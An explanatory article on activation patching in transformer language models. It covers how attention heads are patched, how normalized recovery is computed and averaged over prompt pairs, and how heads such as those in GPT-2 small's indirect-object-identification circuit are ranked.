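# Activation patching and normalized recovery as measures of attention-head influence in transformer language models

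## What is replaced when an attention head is patched?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network contribute to a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, and writes them into a second run on a different input. If the output of the second run moves toward the output of the first, the copied numbers carried information that the behaviour depends on. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour in terms of its components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

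In language models, the component being patched is often an attention head. Much of the published work on patching heads uses GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads that OpenAI released in 2019.

### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture as a series of additions to a running sum. Each position starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its token. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to each one twice. An attention block adds information from the same and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, adds the result of a computation on that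 position alone. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also roughly a sum, with one term from each head, one from each MLP and one from the starting vector. The sum is only approximate because normalisation rescales every term by an amount that depends on all the others.

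Experimenters usually track the logits of two answers rather than those of the whole vocabulary. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the difference between the two log probabilities, so it is positive when the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

### Inside the head

Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that move information between token positions. The heads in a layer work in parallel, each with its own weights. Write `x_i` for the normalised residual stream at position `i`. A single head then computes:

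```
q_i   = x_i W_Q                        query at position i
k_j   = x_j W_K                        key at each position j up to i
v_j   = x_j W_V                        value at each position j up to i

a_ij  = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_head)     attention weights
z_i   = Σ_j a_ij v_j                                mixed values
out_i = z_i W_O                                     added to the residual stream
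```

The attention weights at position `i` are positive and sum to one. The head "attends to" position `j` when the weight on `j` is large. The head uses these weights to take a weighted average of the value vectors, and the output matrix `W_O` maps that average to a vector the size of the residual stream.

The usual patch overwrites `z_i`, the mixture just before the output matrix. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each layer has 12 heads, so `z_i` is a list of 64 numbers. The original implementation concatenates the 12 lists and multiplies all 768 numbers by one shared matrix. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this matrix splits into one block per head. Overwriting one head's 64 numbers therefore changes what that head adds to the stream and leaves the other 11 heads in the layer unchanged. Because the output matrix's weights are fixed, replacing `z_i` has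 the same effect as replacing the head's finished contribution.

This site has a practical advantage in newer models, many of which use grouped-query attention, where several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, so overwriting a shared value vector would alter four heads at once. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, avoids this problem by patching `z`, which is separate for every query head. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, replaces head outputs at the same point. Four query heads also share each group of keys in its model, so when an experiment requires changed keys, the study recomputes the attention scores for only the head being studied and leaves the shared keys unchanged.

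The replacement values can come from the same prompt, run through a different version of the model. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) runs identical text through a model before and after a round of training, and copies the outputs of single heads from the later version into the earlier one.

Patching `z` replaces the combined result of where the head attended and what it read there, so it cannot separate the two. To separate them, researchers intervene earlier in the head's computation, for instance by swapping only the query or by blocking attention to chosen tokens.

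### The running example

The best-studied test case for head patching is indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). The subject (S), "John", appears twice, and its two occurrences are conventionally called S1 and S2. END is the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

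*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small performs this task. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The paper attributes most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

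| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At END, attend to the indirect object and copy its name into the prediction |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Normally contribute little; compensate when an experimenter disables the name movers |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | At END, attend to names and lower their logits |
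| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At END, attend to S2 and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and produce a similar signal by another route |
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | At the token after S1, record which name came just before |

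The circuit runs roughly from the bottom of the table to the top. The previous token, induction and duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and where. The S-inhibition heads carry that information to END, where it changes the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name.

Wang and colleagues tested the copying step fairly directly. They took the residual stream at a name token and passed it through a name mover's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended to that token alone. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Only four of the eight backup name movers (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) behave much like name movers, and Wang and colleagues chose the eight using a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary.

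Later work does not always follow these labels, so they are worth checking against the original paper. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reran the patching experiment and described L10H7 as a backup head, although Wang and colleagues list it as a negative name mover. The two are easy to confuse because L10H7 does start to help once the name movers are disabled. Language models also make mistakes about the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 attributed the work to Anthropic (it came from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley) and called L5H8 a canonical induction head. Wang and colleagues called L5H8 a "fuzzy" induction head because it gives the relevant token less than a tenth of its attention.

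### Three runs

Patching needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is one on which the model gives the target answer. The corrupted prompt differs in a chosen respect, so that the model no longer gives that answer. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right completion. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the positions will not line up. The procedure then has three steps:

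1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache the output `z` of every head at every position.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still counting "Mary" as the right answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's `z` with the cached clean value. Record the logit difference and repeat for the next head.

In pseudocode:

```
clean   = "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to"
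corrupt = "John and Mary went to the office. Mary gave a book to"
```

score(logits) = logits[END, "Mary"] - logits[END, "John"]

logits, cache = run(clean, save every z)
s_clean       = score(logits)

s_corrupt     = score(run(corrupt))

for each head (layer, h):
    logits = run(corrupt, with z[layer, h, positions]
                          set to cache[layer, h, positions])
    s_patched[layer, h] = score(logits)
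```

The first score is normally positive and the second negative. If a patched run's score falls between them, the patch has moved the model part of the way from "John" back to "Mary". Normalized recovery is that movement as a fraction of the gap between the two scores.

Results from a single pair of prompts are unreliable because the two names are not equally common. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises "John" over "Mary" by about one logit, a third of the typical difference on this task. The bias cancels when the experimenter also runs each pair with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts. Testing all 144 heads takes 146 runs per pair, which requires little compute for GPT-2 small but a lot for a large model. Nanda's attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once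 from two forward runs and one backward run. The estimates are decent for small pieces such as head outputs but poor for an entire residual stream.

Studies differ in their choice of `positions` in the pseudocode. Zhang and Nanda overwrote a head's output at every position. Munigety did so only at END, where the name movers act. Patching only at END cannot detect the effect of what the duplicate token heads write at S2, however important it is. Wessel, who studied a different task, chose the position according to the head's role.

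The choice of corrupted prompt limits which heads an experiment can find, because patching has no effect at positions before the first changed token. In this type of transformer, activations at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones, so they are identical in the two runs until the prompts differ. In the John and Mary pair, the first changed token is S2. The previous token heads act at the token after S1, which comes before S2, so patching with this pair cannot detect what they do there.

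### What the rest of the model does with the patch

The third run is identical to the second until the patched head's layer. The other heads in that layer are also unaffected, since they read the residual stream before the patched output is added to it. The MLP in that layer and all later heads and MLPs then recompute their outputs from the altered stream. The final logit difference therefore combines the head's direct contribution to the logits with all its indirect effects through later components.

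For some heads, nearly all of the effect is indirect. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary IOI prompts but replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which the two names were swapped. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When the replacement outputs also carried the wrong name, it fell to −3.16, so the model favoured the subject almost as strongly as it had favoured the indirect object. The name movers were not patched, but they received different queries, so they attended to the subject and copied that name instead.

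Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a late component in the clean run has already received clean input from all the layers below it. The clean output of L9H9 reflects what the S-inhibition heads did in that run, so copying it into the corrupted run also carries over their effect. A large effect from patching L9H9 therefore shows that its output contains the answer, or something close to it, but not that L9H9 computed it.

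Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which holds the other heads fixed so that a change in one head reaches only a chosen destination, such as the queries of the name mover heads or the final logits.

### Denoising, noising and ablation

The three-run procedure copies clean activations into a corrupted run. This is denoising, and it tests what restores the behaviour. The reverse operation, noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run and tests what breaks it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a compact notation. Let `a` be the clean prompt, `a'` the corrupted one, and `M(·)` the head's output on a prompt. Then, with `Y` as the score:

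```
denoising:   Y(a', M(a))     compare with Y(a')
noising:     Y(a, M(a'))     compare with Y(a)
```

In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results when heads compensate for or depend on one another, so comparing head scores from two papers requires first checking which direction each paper used. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that noising is now the default for measuring the importance of components.

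Ablation is an older and cruder method than noising. Both overwrite an activation in a clean run, but in ablation the replacement does not come from a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. *ObserverBench* (2026) also uses mean ablation, at the final token, in its tests on the IOI heads.

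The information that mean ablation removes depends on the reference set. Averaging removes information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, since this is true of all of them. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information at each position. The average is still an activation that no actual prompt produces.

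Patching is more selective than either kind of ablation. A head's output may reflect the language of the text, the kind of word expected next and the identity of a particular name, and zeroing it removes all of these together. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, while using an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language but keeps the landmark. However, patching does not reveal the effect of information that the two prompts share. In the IOI pair, the next word should be a name in both prompts, so the experiment will not identify the heads that establish this.

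### Origins

The idea came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating a change in the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3% and "she" about 22% after "The nurse said that", but about 32% and 2% after "The man said that". To measure how much of that shift passed through one component, they kept the original prompt and set the component to its value under the changed prompt. For attention heads, they changed the attention weights rather than the outputs.

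Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, set out the procedure as clean, corrupted and restored runs and called it causal tracing. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, then restored internal states, MLP outputs or attention outputs, but not single heads. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the most influential single state recovered 8.7 of those points. Random noise has since become less popular as a corruption method, partly because the results are sensitive to the amount of noise.

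Wang and colleagues published their IOI study later the same year. They analyzed individual heads and corrupted prompts by changing names instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda compared variants of activation patching in 2023, using the IOI task as one of their main test cases. Like Wang and colleagues, they divided each change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

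## What does mean normalized recovery measure?

Dividing by that gap turns a change in score into a fraction of a known distance. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching a head moves the corrupted run from −3 to −1. The two prompts lie 6 logits apart and the patch has covered 2 of them, so the head's normalized recovery is one third. In general, with `s` as the score:

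```
R = (s_patched − s_corrupt) / (s_clean − s_corrupt)
```

Mean normalized recovery summarises R over many pairs of prompts. The term doesn't specify which score goes into the formula, which pairs to include, or how to average them. Each of these choices can change the result, sometimes by a lot.

### Reading the value

An R of 0 means that the patched run has the same score as the corrupted run, and an R of 1 means that it has the same score as the clean run. R is a ratio of differences between scores, so adding a constant to all three scores or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number leaves it unchanged. GPT-2 small's fixed bias toward "John" therefore does not affect R, although it shifts every raw score.

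The model changes its answer when the logit difference crosses zero, and the value of R at which this happens depends on the two scores. With scores of 3 and −3, it is 0.5. With scores of 5 and −1, it is one sixth, so a head with an R of 0.3 would flip the answer in the second case but not in the first.

R measures recovery only on the chosen score, so an R of 0 or 1 doesn't describe a patch's full effect. A patch that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally gives an R of 0, even though it changes the output. When R is 1, the patched run matches the clean run on that score, but the model's other predictions may still differ.

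R is negative when the patch moves the score away from its value in the clean run. Patching the negative name movers in the IOI task has this effect. These heads lower the logit of the right answer, "Mary", in the clean run and the logit of "John" in the corrupted run. Copying their clean output into the corrupted run therefore lowers the logit of "Mary" and stops lowering that of "John".

R can also exceed 1. Harmful heads lower the clean score, so a patch that restores only helpful heads can score above it. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because a circuit that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the full score or more. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on learned directions, likewise notes that circuits can recover more than the full model's logit difference. An R of 1.2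 therefore doesn't indicate a better explanation than an R of 0.9, and may indicate a worse one.

The R values of all the heads in a model need not sum to 1, so R is not a share of responsibility, even though many papers print it as a percentage. Each head's R comes from a separate patched run and has the same full gap as its denominator. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, if an output needs both A and B, restoring only one of them recovers nothing, so both have an R of 0. If either one is enough, both have an R of 1 and the total is 2.

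### One ratio under several names

The same formula has many names. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies small transformers trained to predict a property of elliptic curves, calls it the normalized logit difference. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) calls it normalized restoration, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) calls it logit recovery. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses a margin recovery ratio, where the model answers with written-out reasoning in one run and without it in the other. In that paper's control experiment, which patched randomly selected activations into groups of heads on 32 arithmetic problems, the average recovery was −0.0032, close to zero, as expected for such a control.

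*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "mean normalized recovery", but the term is not standardized. Other papers use "recovery" for quantities with a different denominator or no denominator of this kind, so readers can only be sure of the meaning by checking each paper's formula.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) zeroes a group of heads at every position instead of using a corrupted prompt. It then restores the heads' clean activations at some positions and divides the damage this repairs by the damage zeroing caused. This recovery fraction covers everything that zeroing removes, including information that would be the same in both prompts of a matched pair. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies cues that lead a model to pick a particular answer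 letter. It takes the answers that a cue changed and defines recovery as the fraction that flip back when the experimenter patches in head outputs from a run without the cue.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) replaces the denominator with the effect of another patch, which overwrites the model's state at the final token in one layer and every layer after it. It then scores other interventions as fractions of the gain from that patch. This scale is useful for comparing interventions, but a score of 1 means that an intervention does as well as the reference patch, whose effect need not equal the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts.

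Even the standard formula can have an unusual scale. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. In one pair, the clean prompt contains 99 and 61 and the corrupted prompt contains 12 and 61. Patching made the model answer 12 rather than 99, because the patched activations carried the position of the larger number and not its value. The score therefore compares the logits of 12 and 61. Because 12 is not an answer to the clean prompt, the clean run does not show how large a complete effect would be on this score. Hindupur and colleagues say that their denominator, 10 to 13 logits on average, only sets a rough scale.

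### Choosing the score

Any number computed from the model's output can serve as `s`. The logit difference is the usual choice for IOI, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it because it controls for heads that are important but irrelevant to the question. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model produce a name but not choose between "Mary" and "John", so its effect cancels out of the logit difference. The effect would remain in the logit of "Mary" alone, which is the score in *Refit the Probe*. A single logit also has no natural zero, so a patch that raised every logit by 1 would register as recovery even though it left the model's predictions unchanged.

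One weakness of the logit difference is that it can rise either because the right answer gained or because the wrong answer lost, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage to the model produces the second effect. The corrupted run strongly favours "John", with a logit difference of −3. A patch that only disrupts the model's computation makes its predictions more uniform, which raises the logit difference to about 0. The formula then gives an R of 0.5, higher than for most single heads, even though the patch carried no information about "Mary". Checking the two answers' log probabilities separately reveals the problem.

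Some tasks need a modified difference. Numbers can span several tokens, so *Inside VLM Chart Reading* sums the log probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer and subtracts one total from the other. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model chooses among ten levels of confidence, and the score is the logit of its original choice minus the mean logit of the other nine. The paper also computes percentage recovery for the model's stated confidence and for how often its first token changes, so it has three recovery figures for one patch.

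#### Probability

Probability is easier to picture than a logit, but it doesn't change in proportion to the logit difference. If a model is choosing between only two names, a patch that moves the logit difference from −3 to −1, with a clean value of 3, has an R of 0.33 in logits. The same patch raises the probability of the right name from 4.7% to 26.9%, with a clean value of 95.3%, so R in probability is 0.24. If the three logit differences are doubled to −6, −2 and 6, R in logits is still 0.33 but R in probability falls to 0.12. This happens because a given change in the logit difference changes the probability most near 0, where the two names are equally likely. For raw effects, Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar range, in which adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

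This unevenness can change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

Probability is also poor at detecting harmful heads, because it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found this with L11H10, one of the two negative name movers. In their corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. The mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a harmful head needed an effect below −0.027. L11H10's effect was −0.022, which missed the cut-off even though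 patching the head removed about three quarters of the correct name's probability. Logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both negative name movers with it.

A stronger corruption leaves probability less room to fall, which makes harmful heads harder to detect. Zhang and Nanda also replaced all the names in the prompt with three unrelated ones, which cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. They then missed both negative name movers when they measured probability, but again found them using logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the right name still had a probability of 0.13, so the harmful heads had more room to lower it.

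Probability is still useful, mainly because some prompts have many right answers. For example, if a sentence says that a war began in 1732 and leaves the last two digits of the end year blank, any number above 32 is correct. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the valid endings and subtracts those of the invalid ones. Logits can't be summed as simply because they are not shares of a total. The paper also gives a second reason for reporting the probability difference alongside the logit difference, which is that the probability difference always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. Much of this advantage disappears in R, since dividing by the gap already puts prompts on a common scale.

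#### KL divergence and flipped answers

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Used as a score, it compares the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary with those of the clean run. Its value for the clean run is zero, so the formula simplifies. If `D` is the divergence from the clean run's predictions:

```
R_KL = (D_corrupt − D_patched) / D_corrupt
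```

A divergence is never negative, so R_KL cannot exceed 1. Overshooting the clean run counts as a deviation like any other, so leaving out harmful heads no longer earns false credit. But every change in the output affects the measure, including changes unrelated to the choice between "Mary" and "John".

Counting answers that flip back ignores every change that does not alter the model's top choice. With scores of 3 and −3, a head with an R of 0.45 on every prompt would flip no answers, and a head with an R of 0.55 would flip them all. When Hindupur and colleagues extended their task to three numbers, the share of changed answers was too close to zero to be informative, so they switched to the logit-based ratio, which did respond to the patches. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such counts more suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis than for searching for components, where many heads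 each contribute a little.

Once the model has run, calculating another score takes almost no extra compute. Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several, and they trust the logit difference most when the scores conflict.

### Averaging over prompts

Write `Δ_i` for the change that the patch causes on pair `i`, and `G_i` for the gap between the clean and corrupted scores on that pair. There are two common ways to combine the pairs:

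```
mean of ratios = (1/n) Σ (Δ_i / G_i)
ratio of means = (Σ Δ_i) / (Σ G_i)
```

They can disagree badly. Here is a small example with three pairs:

| Pair | Gap | Change after patching | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The mean of the ratios is (0.5 + 0.5 + 4.0) / 3 = 1.67, which implies that the head more than restores the behaviour. The ratio of the means is 6.4 / 12.1 = 0.53, or about half restored. The whole difference comes from pair 3, where the model's outputs for the two prompts barely differed before patching. If the change on that pair had been −0.4, the mean of the ratios would have dropped to −1.00, but the ratio of the means only to 0.46.

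The ratio of means is a weighted average of the R values, with each pair weighted by its gap. Pair 3 gets less than 1% of the weight in the ratio of means and a third in the mean of ratios. The two averages agree when R is unrelated to gap size and differ more as that relation gets stronger.

The mean of ratios describes the typical pair, while the ratio of means describes total behaviour across the set, which comes mostly from pairs where the model is confident. If a head mattered only on hard prompts with small gaps, its effect would barely show in the ratio of means. But the mean of ratios is hardly usable when some gaps are close to zero. A larger sample does not fix this, because each new pair could also have a tiny denominator. The median of the individual ratios, 0.5 in the example, is a reasonable alternative if every pair should count equally.

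Recent papers differ on whether to average before or after dividing. Hindupur and colleagues compute R for each example and then average over 400 examples. Their gaps average 10 to 13 logits, so small denominators are less of a problem than in most papers, but their sets of three-digit numbers still include a few examples in which the gap is zero or negative. Shih and colleagues divide the mean change by the mean gain from their all-layer patch.

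Yoshida and colleagues average over prompts and over both directions of patching. They study models trained to describe how fine-tuning changed their own safety. Each experiment gives the same text to a pair of fine-tuned models, one that became safer and one that became riskier. The score compares the log probabilities of "safer" and "riskier" after the words "I became slightly". Neither model is the corrupted one, so each can supply activations to the other. Averaging the two directions is therefore natural, but it can hide a component that matters in only one direction. With ordinary clean and corrupted prompts, denoising and noising test different things, so it would be better to report the directions separately.

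### When the gap is close to zero

Some researchers report logits instead of the ratio when its denominator is close to zero. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies hidden triggers that make a model change language. As a control, it scrambled the trigger's tokens, which left the clean and corrupted scores nearly identical. Normalizing would have turned any small fluctuation into a very large percentage, so the paper plotted this control in logits, and the line stayed flat.

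Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, replaced the ratio with a ranking. Their models score how likely two passages are to share an author. The clean run uses a passage by the same author, and the corrupted run uses one by someone else. One of their models compresses its scores into a narrow range, which made the ratio unstable. They therefore reported how often the patched model still scored the same author's passage above the other one. They call this measure rank recovery and apply it to whole layers, not to heads. It cannot exceed 100%, but it counts narrow and wide margins the same, so it has the same limits as counting flipped answers.

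The gap is negative when the model favours the right answer more on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one. The ratio then has the wrong sign, so a patch that helps the right answer gets a negative R. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) met this problem in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, which studies a non-transformer model that performs the IOI task with about 96% accuracy. They searched automatically for a circuit that maximised the ratio, but on prompts the model got wrong, maximising it would have favoured circuits that made the errors worse. They therefore divided by the absolute value of the gap, and set the gap to 1 wherever it was exactly zero.

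Dividing by the absolute value of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores gives helpful patches a positive sign on every prompt, but a result of 1 no longer always means "like the clean run". For example, if the clean score is −1 and the corrupted score is 1, the clean run gets (−1 − 1) / 2 = −1. The absolute value also doesn't help when the gap is tiny but not zero, since dividing by 0.1 still multiplies everything by ten.

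### Which pairs count

The most common remedy is to drop the pairs on which the model fails, though the criteria vary. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), which adds typing errors to mathematics problems, keeps a pair if the model solves the clean version. In one experiment, 84 of 100 pairs qualified. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) keeps a pair only if the model gets the corrupted version wrong. For their three-number task, Hindupur and colleagues required correct answers to both prompts in all four orders of the numbers, which left 1,341 of 1,400 sets. Yoshida and colleagues used a stricter criterion, requiring both models in a pair to describe themselves correctly in response to all 50 versions of the question.

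If the model prefers the target answer on the clean prompt and the other answer on the corrupted prompt, the gap between the two scores is positive but may still be small, as with scores of 0.05 and −0.05. Checking only the clean prompt does not guarantee a positive gap. An experimenter who wants to exclude unstable ratios needs to set a minimum gap, and should do so before looking at any patched scores.

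A filter also changes what the average describes. In the experiment with 84 surviving pairs, patching the best layer recovered 82.1% of the gap. This figure applies only to problems that the model can solve when they contain no errors, not to the 16 pairs that the filter removed. That restriction is sensible if the goal is to explain how a model succeeds at a task. It is a problem if the goal is to measure how often the mechanism operates, because the filter has removed the prompts on which the mechanism may have failed.

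Filtering can also distort comparisons between models, since it keeps different prompts for each one. In the hardest group of passages in Kulumba and colleagues' study, 28 of 50 cases passed the filter for one model and 33 for another. The weaker model's average is therefore taken over a smaller and probably easier set. Restricting the comparison to cases that every model gets right would remove that difference.

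### Intervals and reporting

When a ratio of means is calculated from a limited number of prompts, both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain. Shih and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data with replacement. They drew 2,000 samples from their 64 prompts and recalculated both the mean change and the mean reference gain each time, keeping each prompt's two values together. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean reference gain was 2.64, with a 95% interval from 2.21 to 3.10. Treating it as fixed would have ignored an uncertainty of about 17% in either direction.

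Patching the model's state at one layer had a normalized effect of −0.015, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.005, so any benefit was very small. Adding a large steering vector had an effect of 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.08, so it may have fallen short of the reference or exceeded it. Shih and colleagues also checked that the reference gain was positive in all 2,000 samples. If it had come close to zero in some of them, the interval would have been meaningless.

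A bootstrap should resample whatever varies independently. Yoshida and colleagues average 500 values, but these come from 10 pairs of models with 50 versions of the question each. Treating them as 500 independent observations would probably make the interval too narrow. Small samples also limit the precision of flipped-answer measures. Some conditions in *Many Biases, One Circuit* have ten test cases, so recovery can only change in steps of 10 percentage points.

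The symbol "±" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *Refit the Probe* reports a recovery of 97.5 ± 4.4% across four random seeds. The error bars in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* show one standard deviation across 30 prompts, while those of Hindupur and colleagues show one standard error over 400 examples. With 30 prompts, the standard deviation is more than five times the standard error of the mean, so the two sets of error bars cannot be compared by eye.

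A reader can interpret a mean recovery only if the report states the score, the averaging rule, the filter, the number of prompt pairs and the uncertainty interval. It also helps to include the mean gap. An entry might read: "R = 0.31 (95% bootstrap interval 0.27 to 0.35); logit difference; ratio of means; 412 of 500 pairs, keeping those where the model answered both prompts correctly; mean gap 5.8 logits." The reader can then multiply R by the mean gap to find that the patch moved the logit difference by about 1.8 on average.

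## How are single heads ranked, and what changes the order?

To rank heads, the experimenter patches one head at a time, computes its mean normalized recovery over the prompt pairs, and sorts the heads by the result. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this sweep takes 72,000 patched passes over 500 pairs, plus 1,000 unpatched ones. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, so a sweep over 200 pairs takes more than a million passes through a model over 500 times as large.

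Munigety ran a sweep on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. L9H9 came first with a recovery of +1.02, so its clean output was enough on its own to reach the clean score. The other two name movers, L9H6 and L10H0, completed the top three. L10H7, a negative name mover, had a strongly negative recovery. No S-inhibition head made the top three, but other experimenters who swept the same model on the same task found the S-inhibition heads more easily than the name movers.

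### Where to draw the line

A ranking doesn't determine how many heads to keep, so experimenters need a cutoff rule. The simplest is to keep the top k heads. This makes it easy to compare models or methods, but k stays the same regardless of how many heads matter.

Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean adapts to the data, but the mean and standard deviation include the influential heads, so one very strong head raises the cut-off for the rest. Suppose that one of 144 heads has an R of 1, another has an R of 0.15, and the others have an R of 0. The cut-off is then about 0.18, which excludes the second head. Without the first head, the cut-off would be about 0.03 and would include it. The rule can also select heads when none has a real effect. If all 144 effects were normally distributed noise, six or seven would fall outside two standard deviations.

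A fixed threshold avoids both problems, but someone has to choose its value. *HydraHead* (2026) makes a 1.7-billion-parameter model more efficient by replacing most of its attention heads with a simpler kind. To decide which heads to keep, it measures how much of the clean-corrupted gap each head accounts for when patched with corrupted activations, and counts an effect of at least 0.01 as important. It then multiplies each head's effect by the fraction of tests on which the head passes this threshold. A head with an effect of 0.40 that passes on one test in four therefore scores 0.10, below a head with an effect of 0.15 that passes on all four. This scoring favours heads with a broad role, so it suits a model that must keep all its abilities but would be a poor way to find the heads behind one narrow behaviour.

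*ObserverBench* takes uncertainty into account when ranking heads. In a model with 784 query heads, it first ranked the heads by how much they attended to the right token relative to distractors, and ablated only the top 32. It then selected eight of these by the lower end of a bootstrap interval for their effect, with at most two from any layer. Under this rule, a head with a large but erratic effect can rank below one with a smaller, steadier effect. On 256 new prompts, ablating the eight heads did much more damage than ablating control heads from the same layers.

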